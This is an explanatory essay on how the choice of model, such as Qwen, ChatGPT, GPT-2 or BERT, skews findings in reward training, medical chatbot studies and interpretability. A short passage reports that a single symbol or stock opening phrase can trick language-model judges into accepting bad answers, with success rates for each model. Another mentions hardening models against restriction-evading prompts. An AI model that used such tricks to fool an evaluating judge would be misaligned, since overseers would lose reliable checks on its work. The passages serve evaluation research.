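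Researchers have identified eight ways of using a model, five of which are possible only with its weights. Of the other three, fine-tuning and examining the model's internals mostly require the weights, but prompting does not.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers (%) | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67 | To a limited extent |
| Examining internals | 27 | To a limited extent |
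| Compressing a model so that it runs on less hardware | 27 | No |
| Modifying it in other ways | 16 | No |
| Continuing its general training on large amounts of text | 8 | No |
| Combining models | 8 | No |
| Measuring how it runs on different hardware | 1 | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

Miller and colleagues then reviewed 129 papers that used two closed model families, GPT-4 and Claude 3. All of the papers prompted the models rather than fine-tuning them. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API.

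The contrast is partly a result of the method, because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model. Their sample shows which experiments are impossible when the weights are private, but not how often researchers only prompt Llama.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is an example of partial access. As of June 2025, customers could upload up to 512 megabytes of examples, pick one of three training methods and adjust a few settings. They could see some measures of progress but never the weights. The upload limit had been a gigabyte when the project began, so a researcher who had planned around it might have had to redesign the experiment.

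Even limited access is enough for some important comparisons. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" to test whether they would learn that "B is A". The training data was small enough for OpenAI's API, so the researchers could test GPT-3 as well as Llama-1. Both failed, which is reasonable evidence that the problem is not limited to one model family.

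Some findings about open models can't be checked on closed ones. A team in Singapore found several layers in Llama-2 and Mistral that were critical for safety, and edited them to make the models better at resisting prompts designed to get round their restrictions. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat this on GPT-4, and researchers can't work out what the result would be by reweighting those from Llama and Mistral.

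Some questions require a model's training data as well as its weights, and none of the eight families came with public training data. Tracing a model's behaviour back to the text it learned from requires a model such as OLMo or BLOOM, whose developers released both. Each additional requirement leaves fewer models to choose from, and those that remain may be less capable or less widely used.

Some researchers prefer open models for reasons other than the experiments that open weights allow. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises social scientists to start with small, open models, mainly because others can then replicate the work. That is a strong reason when the model is a tool, for example to sort newspaper articles by topic, since readers care about the articles rather than the model. It is a weaker reason when the model is the subject, because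 a perfectly replicable study of a small Qwen model may still be a poor guide to what ChatGPT tells its users.

### ChatGPT in medical research

In medicine, by contrast, researchers mostly study closed models. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle et al., 2025) reviewed 137 studies of how well chatbots summarise medical evidence and give health advice. Of these, 136 tested closed models and only two tested open ones. ChatGPT appeared in 135.

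Huo and colleagues also recorded why researchers chose the chatbot they tested, but 121 of the 137 studies gave no reason. Most of the researchers were clinicians, and the experiments consisted of typing in questions and grading the answers, so they probably chose ChatGPT because it was famous and required no programming. Miller and colleagues note that closed models often suit researchers outside computer science because running an open-weight model takes expertise and hardware that they may not have.

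The choice would matter less if readers could tell exactly which model the researchers had tested. Only one study fully described the version of its model, and only 59 of the ChatGPT studies specified GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. ChatGPT is an app, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times, so the name alone doesn't identify the model a study tested.

The timing explains some of the imbalance. Huo and colleagues searched the literature in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when there were few alternatives and GPT dominated research in general. Later reviews show a smaller skew in the same direction. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies, of which 170 tested ChatGPT and 25 tested at least one open-source model. More than half of the 187 studies compared several models, but mostly closed ones.

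The largest review is Chen, Alyakin and colleagues' *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (2026), which used language models to help identify and analyse 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. OpenAI's models made up 65.7 percent of the models evaluated, and Google's Gemini and its predecessor Bard another 13.1 percent. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 135 out of 137 because they are shares of models rather than studies. A paper that tested ChatGPT and three rivals, for example, would lower OpenAI's share.

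Chen and colleagues also found that only 1,048 of the studies, or 23 percent, used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The other studies used simulated cases or exam-style questions, which are much easier to obtain than patient records. Testing more models would not fix this sample-level skew in the questions.

### What people use

Whether medical researchers overstudy ChatGPT depends on how many people use it. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 percent of American adults surveyed in February 2026 had ever used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok and 6 percent Claude. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) reports that an average of 22 percent of people across six countries had used ChatGPT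 in the previous week, far more than had used any other tool.

The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness. A doctor who wants to know what patients are reading has good reason to test ChatGPT first, so the near-absence of open-weight models from these studies is less worrying than it looks.

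Gemini is probably the clearest case of a widely used model that researchers have understudied. In Pew's survey, nearly twice as many Americans used ChatGPT as Gemini, but clinical researchers evaluated OpenAI's models five times as often as Google's. Among papers across all of science that covered only one model family, the ratio in 2026 was seven to one. The mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest. Some of the clinical studies predate Bard, and Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot, so ChatGPT's lead may be larger among regular users.

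Qwen looks like the opposite case. It isn't among the seven chatbots in Pew's results, yet 22 percent of the papers that used only one model family used Qwen. But Pew surveyed Americans, so its results don't cover use in China, and many people use models through other companies' software without knowing which model is behind it.

Data from developers helps a little with the second problem. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, measured the marketplace's traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models processed 14.37 trillion tokens and Qwen's processed 5.59 trillion.

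The order is reversed in research. Among 2026 papers that used only one model family, more than seven times as many used Qwen as used DeepSeek. A likely reason is that Qwen comes in small versions that a university laboratory can retrain, while DeepSeek's best-known models are far too large for most laboratories. Developers who use a marketplace don't need to worry about size, because somebody else runs the hardware.

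OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers are not typical AI users. Its figures also leave out people who download models and run them privately, which is where a small free model would do best. The rankings also change quickly. By July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, but none was a Qwen model (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Researchers seem to study Qwen more than its use justifies, but no available figure shows by how much.

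Convenience favours open-weight models when researchers want to retrain a model or look inside it, as many in AI safety do, and the most popular chatbot when they only want to ask questions and grade the answers. As a result, most of what outside researchers know about the inner workings of language models comes from model families that few patients consult, while most studies of chatbots' medical advice concern models that outsiders can't inspect. If ChatGPT repeatedly gives a dangerous answer about a drug, doctors who notice can report the error but can't examine the model to find the cause. Researchers could look for the same error in Qwen and trace its cause there, but they would still have to show that the explanation also applies to ChatGPT.

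## Random-reward training on Qwen and on other models

In 2025, researchers raised a Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by more than 20 points by training it with random rewards. The same training had little effect on models from other families and made some worse. Qwen is the open-weight family that researchers use most, and many papers on training with rewards had relied on it.

### Learning from checked answers

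The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning in subjects where a program can check the result, mainly mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual procedure. The model writes several answers to the same problem. A checker compares each final result with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm, most often one called GRPO, then works out how each answer did relative to the group:

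advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

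Much of the academic work on RLVR used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small open-weight model that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics and that was unusually good at it for its size. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert adds that RLVR produces its largest gains on the Qwen 2.5 models. This makes it easier to get a clear result from a few days of training, but it also means that researchers were choosing a model for its unusual response to the method they were studying.

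### A coin toss in place of the answer key

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several increasingly useless rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself had given most often before training | 27.1 |
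| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the strangest of these rewards because it carries no information about the answers. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too. Over many tosses, the pushes in each direction should cancel out, so the share of right answers among those rewarded should not explain why the coin toss works. Rewarding 70 percent of answers or one in a thousand eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while never giving a reward changed nothing.

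Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models, including four from the Llama family and two from OLMo. Correct rewards produced large gains in the OLMo models, but random and wrong-answer rewards left their performance roughly unchanged. The Llama models gained little from random and wrong-answer rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with the same set-up and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama.

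### Papers that tested only Qwen

Shao and colleagues cite ten papers whose conclusions rested mainly on experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Several had proposed ways to train a model with few or no correct answers, and took a higher score as evidence that the new reward worked. That inference fails if nearly any reward raises the score. A hypothetical new reward that raised the untrained model's score by 22 points would do less than one point better than random rewards.

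Shao and colleagues retested two published methods on other models. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer to each test question, and the other trains it on a single problem. On Qwen, both did about as well as training with correct rewards, but on other model families they often produced no gain. The original papers' results on Qwen may have been accurate, but their methods were much less general than readers would have assumed.

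The same problem affects claims about how much error RLVR can tolerate. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent. A researcher who tried only Qwen could reasonably have concluded that RLVR hardly needs an accurate checker.

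The random-reward results are an example of mechanism-level skew. Both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math that Shao and colleagues trained improved with every reward in the table, so a careful team using only these models could have repeated the result many times and become more confident that it applied to training in general. Only tests on a second model family showed that the result depended on the model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

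### Qwen's low starting score

Part of the gain may come from measuring the untrained model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their starting scores with Alibaba's figures and with the standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does under proper testing.

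Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to how researchers present a question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a set of markers that divides a conversation into turns, lowered the score substantially. The base model had never seen those markers in training. RLVR brought the score back to roughly what it would have been without the template, so much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template. But the template alone doesn't explain why random rewards helped Qwen and harmed Llama.

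Answer format can distort the results of ordinary RLVR too. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models that developers had trained on mathematics with correct rewards and then compared with the original models on general multiple-choice tests. The scoring programs required a boxed answer, so an original model could get no credit for writing "The correct answer is B" while the trained model got full marks for putting the same B in a box. When Lyu rescored the answers with a program that accepted either form, the average gain for four pairs of 7B models, three of them Qwen, fell from 22.5 points to 4.0.

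Lyu's result doesn't transfer to MATH-500, where the original and trained models both boxed nearly all their answers, so the format gain was close to zero. It also almost vanished in a pair of larger 32B models. Boxing is therefore a poor explanation for the random-reward result, but it is a good reason to doubt claims that training on mathematics improves a small model's answers in unrelated subjects.

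### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues start their explanation with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code when answering math problems. Before any reinforcement learning, the model did this in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 percent when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6 percent.

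If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score by 10 points to about 59.5 percent, a little under half of the 21.4-point gain. Even this estimate may overstate the effect, because the model may have used code on easier problems. A more direct test made every answer start with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also fell by 19.4 points, so the habit of using code helps the mathematics models but not the whole Qwen family.

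Code can't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped working, as they had predicted. But the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

They also proposed that random rewards could strengthen a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can change the probability of a token. The usual limit is 20 percent either way. Above the upper limit, rewards can't raise a token's probability any further, but penalties can still lower it. Below the lower limit, penalties can't lower it any further, but rewards can still raise it.

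Wu and colleagues give an example of how clipping affects common tokens. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The probability can fall to the lower limit of 0.68, where the rule allows only upward pushes. On average, random rewards therefore make the token more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and gets no consistent push. Clipping thus reinforces whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python.

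Experiments on clipping have produced conflicting results. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards with clipping turned off. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues likewise found that two algorithms without GRPO's biases left Qwen's performance flat. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, often saw improvement without clipping and sometimes saw a decline with it. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio may understate clipping's effect, because the ordinary signal keeps changing direction under random rewards, while a small correction that always goes the same way can add up.

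Chance may account for some of the disagreement. Shao and colleagues report that training without clipping could raise or lower performance depending on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. With clipping, Oertell and colleagues saw GRPO improve Qwen on one seed and harm it on another. When results vary this much, a few runs aren't enough to settle the question.

### Memorised test questions

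Wu and colleagues proposed the simpler explanation that Qwen's training data included the test, a problem researchers call contamination. MATH-500 is public, and its problems and solutions are widely copied online, so they could easily have ended up in that data.

To check for memorization, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the questions, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete questions correctly, while Llama answered 2.4 percent. On a test released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out, neither model completed any question.

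This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the problems, but not that random rewards work by helping it recall the answers. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. The comparison isn't perfect, since the new problems had long decimal answers and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. Shao and colleagues' results on a 2025 competition also suggest that recall plays a role. Their weak and useless rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, compared with about 10 points from random rewards on the 2024 competition. But each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than 3 points.

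Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside a Qwen model in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They copied internal values from a version trained with useless rewards into the original, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the improved answers. Layers 18 to 20 appeared to trigger the recall of stored answers. The researchers could increase or reduce the gain on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. They found no comparable pattern in Llama or OLMo, but the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two of the eight authors work at Alibaba, which has no obvious interest in finding that its models memorised the tests.

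This is the best evidence that memory contributes to the gain, because it comes from an intervention. Its main weakness is that Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have improved on some of those questions for other reasons, such as a switch to Python. Memorising exact answers also doesn't easily explain why Qwen can still solve familiar problems after someone changes the numbers. Lambert suspects that Alibaba trained it on altered copies of the test questions, which would make it harder to distinguish remembering a solution from knowing how to find one.

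### The case for model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They define the damage from random rewards as the push towards correct answers that is lost when a coin toss replaces the answer key. If *c* of a group's *G* answers are correct, the average damage is:

*c* × (*G* − *c*) / *G*

For 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are, so a model that gets nearly everything right suffers little damage. But the formula also gives about 0.9 when only one answer is correct, and the average damage always equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given. The formula can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less during training, but not why the score rises.

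The experiments are more persuasive. Random rewards raised a version of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although that run later broke down. The larger QwQ-32B also improved on harder competition problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains, even though its training data may also have included the test. *Mirage or Method?* also concludes that such odd results depend on whether a model is already strong at the task.

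However, neither of the two successful models is a clean test outside the Qwen family. QwQ comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. The Llama model was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both DeepSeek-R1 and the original Llama show contamination on MATH-500.

Wu and colleagues reject the explanation that random rewards help Qwen because it is a stronger model. Qwen also outperformed Llama on their new arithmetic problems, yet random rewards did not reliably improve it there. Chen and colleagues could reply that a model's strength depends on the task, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did not improve when they trained it on harder competition problems.

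### Random rewards on OLMo

The newest experiments suggest that all three explanations are incomplete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2, one of the model families in which Shao and colleagues had found no benefit from random rewards. OLMo's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Mao and colleagues tested these on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

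Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of only 4.3 points when applied to a checkpoint from the end of general training on web text, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. When applied to a checkpoint from shortly after the start of the next stage, which uses more carefully selected material, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 percent. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The effect didn't last, and across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

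Mao and colleagues also trained the checkpoints from just before and just after the change on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Both checkpoints learned from the same answers, so the difference can't come from answer quality, the explanation Chen and colleagues' theory would suggest.

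In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever got above 23 percent. The prompts contained no problem to solve or remember, so the training probably brought out some general habit that the model associates with mathematics. They accept that this habit may just be a more reliable way of writing out answers.

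Random rewards failed on the finished OLMo model but worked on some earlier versions, so the claim that they work on Qwen but not on OLMo is too broad. Memorisation still seems the best explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, where the evidence of contamination is strong, but it can't explain the OLMo results. Nobody has shown how to predict which checkpoints will respond to random rewards.

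### What the maths results mean for safety research

These experiments measured performance on mathematics and other tests with right answers, not whether models deceive users or help with dangerous requests. They therefore can't show that safety findings from Qwen are wrong or fail to apply elsewhere. Contamination is also a particular problem for public tests with fixed answers, which many safety experiments don't use.

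The random-reward results point to a mistake that safety researchers could make. Suppose a team rewards a Qwen model for admitting when it doesn't know something, and its honesty score rises by 20 points. The reward may have taught it to be more honest, or the training may have strengthened a habit that Qwen already had and other models lack. A random-reward control would help distinguish between these explanations, and testing a second model family would show whether the result was general.

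Work closer to safety offers some evidence that models differ. Gupta and Joshi describe tests of language models as judges of other models' answers. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase could trick a judge into accepting a bad answer. On average, this worked 80.6 percent of the time on Llama-3-70B and 66.8 percent on Qwen2.5-72B, but only 14.6 percent on GPT-4o and 6.0 percent on OpenAI's o1. Someone who generalized from the two open-weight judges would have greatly overestimated how easy the closed ones were to fool.

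Scale may limit what researchers can learn from small open models, even if they test several families. Lambert guessed in 2025 that OpenAI used 1 to 3 percent of o1's total computing power for the stages after its initial training, and 10 to 30 percent for its successor, o3. Academic experiments use far less computing power. Lambert thinks small training runs mostly bring out what a model can already do, while much larger ones may teach it new behaviour.

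## Interpretability findings from BERT, GPT-2 and other open models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its output. Yan and colleagues, for example, copied internal values from one version of Qwen into another to find the layers that recalled memorised answers. In Anthropic's (2025) approach, researchers first identify features, the building blocks a model computes with, such as a pattern of activity that appears whenever the text is about medicine. They then trace the circuits through which features interact to produce an answer.

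Developers want such explanations partly because what a model writes may not show why it acted. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The alternative is to read the numbers a model computes internally. Anthropic can do this with its own closed models, but outsiders can mostly do it only with open-weight ones.

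### Twenty-five copies of BERT

In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Researchers studied it in thousands of papers, and most downloaded the same few checkpoints because training their own was expensive.

Training begins from random numbers and presents the examples in random order, so the same procedure produces a different model each time. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. A finding about the downloaded BERT might be true only of that artifact, much as some findings about flies were true only of old laboratory strains. To find out, the team trained 25 new BERTs with settings close to the original's and released them all.

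On most standard language tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the new ones. Gender bias varied much more from one copy to another. Sellam and colleagues built each BERT into a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" means the doctor or the patient. They then measured how closely the program's tendency to link "he" or "she" to each of 60 occupations matched the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. The program's accuracy hardly depended on which BERT it used, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one copy could have found very little gender stereotyping or a lot, depending on the copy.

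Sellam and colleagues next gave each model some extra training on sentences with the pronouns swapped, a known treatment for this bias. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most of the 25 models improved. But the treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so anyone who compared an untreated model at 0.1 with a different, treated one at 0.4 would have concluded that the treatment backfired. The finding that the treatment works held up when BERT was retrained, but the amount of bias varied too much between models for any single figure to describe BERT.

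### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The bias experiment measured BERT's behavior, not the internal mechanisms behind it. Researchers usually studied such mechanisms in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described one of its best-known circuits, which chooses between two names. If a sentence has John and Mary going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary".

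The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the point where the model is choosing the next one. Researchers find the heads that matter by activation patching. They run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one in which Mary gives the drink, which makes the right answer "John". Then they run the original again, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered sentence. If the model now leans towards "John", that head was carrying information about the answer. The heads that perform the last step, called name movers, copy the correct name from earlier in the sentence.

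Patching can also test the whole circuit. Researchers replace all activations outside it with those from the altered sentence. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is sufficient for the task.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same circuit in Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave at least 80 percent of the full model's performance. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training regardless of model size, at about the time the model learned the task. Later in training, some heads stopped performing their function and others took over, but the circuit still carried out the same sequence of steps. The steps were also similar across model sizes, although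 larger models used more components.

The outline of the algorithm carried over from GPT-2 to Pythia, but one type of attention head had the opposite effect on the task. In GPT-2, these heads make the model less likely to repeat a word it has already seen, which here makes the correct name less likely. Similar heads in Pythia help because they make the wrong name, which appears twice, less likely.

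This evidence is encouraging, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. Tigges and colleagues chose simple tasks that even small models could learn. They left the two largest Pythia models out of the circuit search because of the compute required, and they studied no fine-tuned models, though nearly all chatbots are fine-tuned.

### Neurons in retrained GPT-2 models

Between the attention layers, a language model has layers of neurons, units that each compute a single number from their inputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) asked whether retraining a model produces the same neurons. They compared five GPT-2 models trained on the same data from different random starting weights, which is about the easiest test of whether neurons are universal.

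They ran 100 million tokens through all five models. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most closely, and averaged those four best correlations. Some neurons will match by luck, so they repeated the calculation with the other models' neurons randomly mixed together and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

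Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its average best match exceeded its mixed baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold that they admit has no principled basis. A hypothetical neuron with an average best match of 0.75 and a mixed baseline of 0.20 would qualify, since the difference is 0.55.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 percent, passed the test for universality. The share was nearly the same in a small Pythia model, but it was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small, the model researchers favour. A study of GPT-2 small alone would therefore have found a share of universal neurons more than three times as high as in either of the other models.

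The neurons that did recur usually had an obvious function. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, some to medical text, and one made the model less likely to produce a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that over 80 percent of universal neurons stayed universal later in training, and that disabling them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

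Broader patterns were more consistent than single neurons. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote particular words became common past halfway through the layers, and neurons that suppress words outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Similarly, in circuits, the steps lasted longer than the heads that carried them out. A description of what one model's layers do at each depth might therefore help in studying another model, but a catalogue of its neurons would be of little use.

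### A circuit in Chinchilla

Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small, and the company never released its weights. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues could study it because they worked there. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it links the correct answer to its letter.

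Smaller models could not have shown how a model matches its answer to a letter. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25 percent, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25 and 26 percent when they had to give the letter, while the 70-billion version scored 68 percent. The 7-billion version scored 32 percent when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match it to a letter.

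The methods developed on small models also worked on Chinchilla, which has 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers in total. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of these accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect towards the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which focus on the letter beside the right answer and copy it.

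Explaining how those heads choose the letter was harder. On ordinary questions, they seemed to use something like a position in a list, so that the third answer leads to the third letter. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explained only part of what the heads did. Lieberum and colleagues also focused mainly on the end of the circuit, and they used six subjects that Chinchilla was good at. Their result shows that researchers can locate the important parts of a large model with tools used on GPT-2, but it gives much less reason to think they can fully understand those parts.

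### Did one image model mislead the field?

Many interpretability researchers gave up on reading individual neurons. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata traces this partly to InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that he calls the early field's model organism. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of hardly any neurons in its last layer. They explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated ones into the same neuron. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, additional models trained to separate the concepts.

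Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce the original evidence, now thinks he misread it. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If he is right, a design fault in one convenient model helped persuade researchers that neurons in neural networks were generally hard to interpret, which would be a clear case of mechanism-level skew. InceptionV1 was not the only evidence, though. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its loosest measure.

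Cammarata's new estimate for language models comes from Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In audits he calls preliminary, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He says the numbers depend on how much weak activity one counts and what qualifies as a single function. They are also compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' low figures, because a neuron can have a clear function in one model even if no single neuron has that function in another.

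The essay drew both excitement and scepticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, much as knowing most of the words in a language differs from being able to follow a book written in it.

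Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do. Using a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this result is less impressive because the alternative passages were random text. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons have unrelated jobs. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it is more a development of the essay's claim than an independent check.

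### What Anthropic found in Llama

Later that month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) approached the question by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One example is a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the Gospel writer John. The neuron has a single function when judged by what it contributes to the output, although it has two unrelated functions when judged by what activates it.

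Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact were generally related to that fact. The "John" neuron is in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has its own closed models, but both posts use open-weight models. The second, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons as safety tools.

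The 1 percent figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 percent. A neuron that handled cats in one sentence and tax law in another would fail his test but could pass the other team's, as long as it never added both concepts at once. The two teams share a more modest conclusion, that neurons in current open models are easier to read than researchers believed in 2023. Evidence from two model families and two methods makes that fairly convincing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add some support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features.

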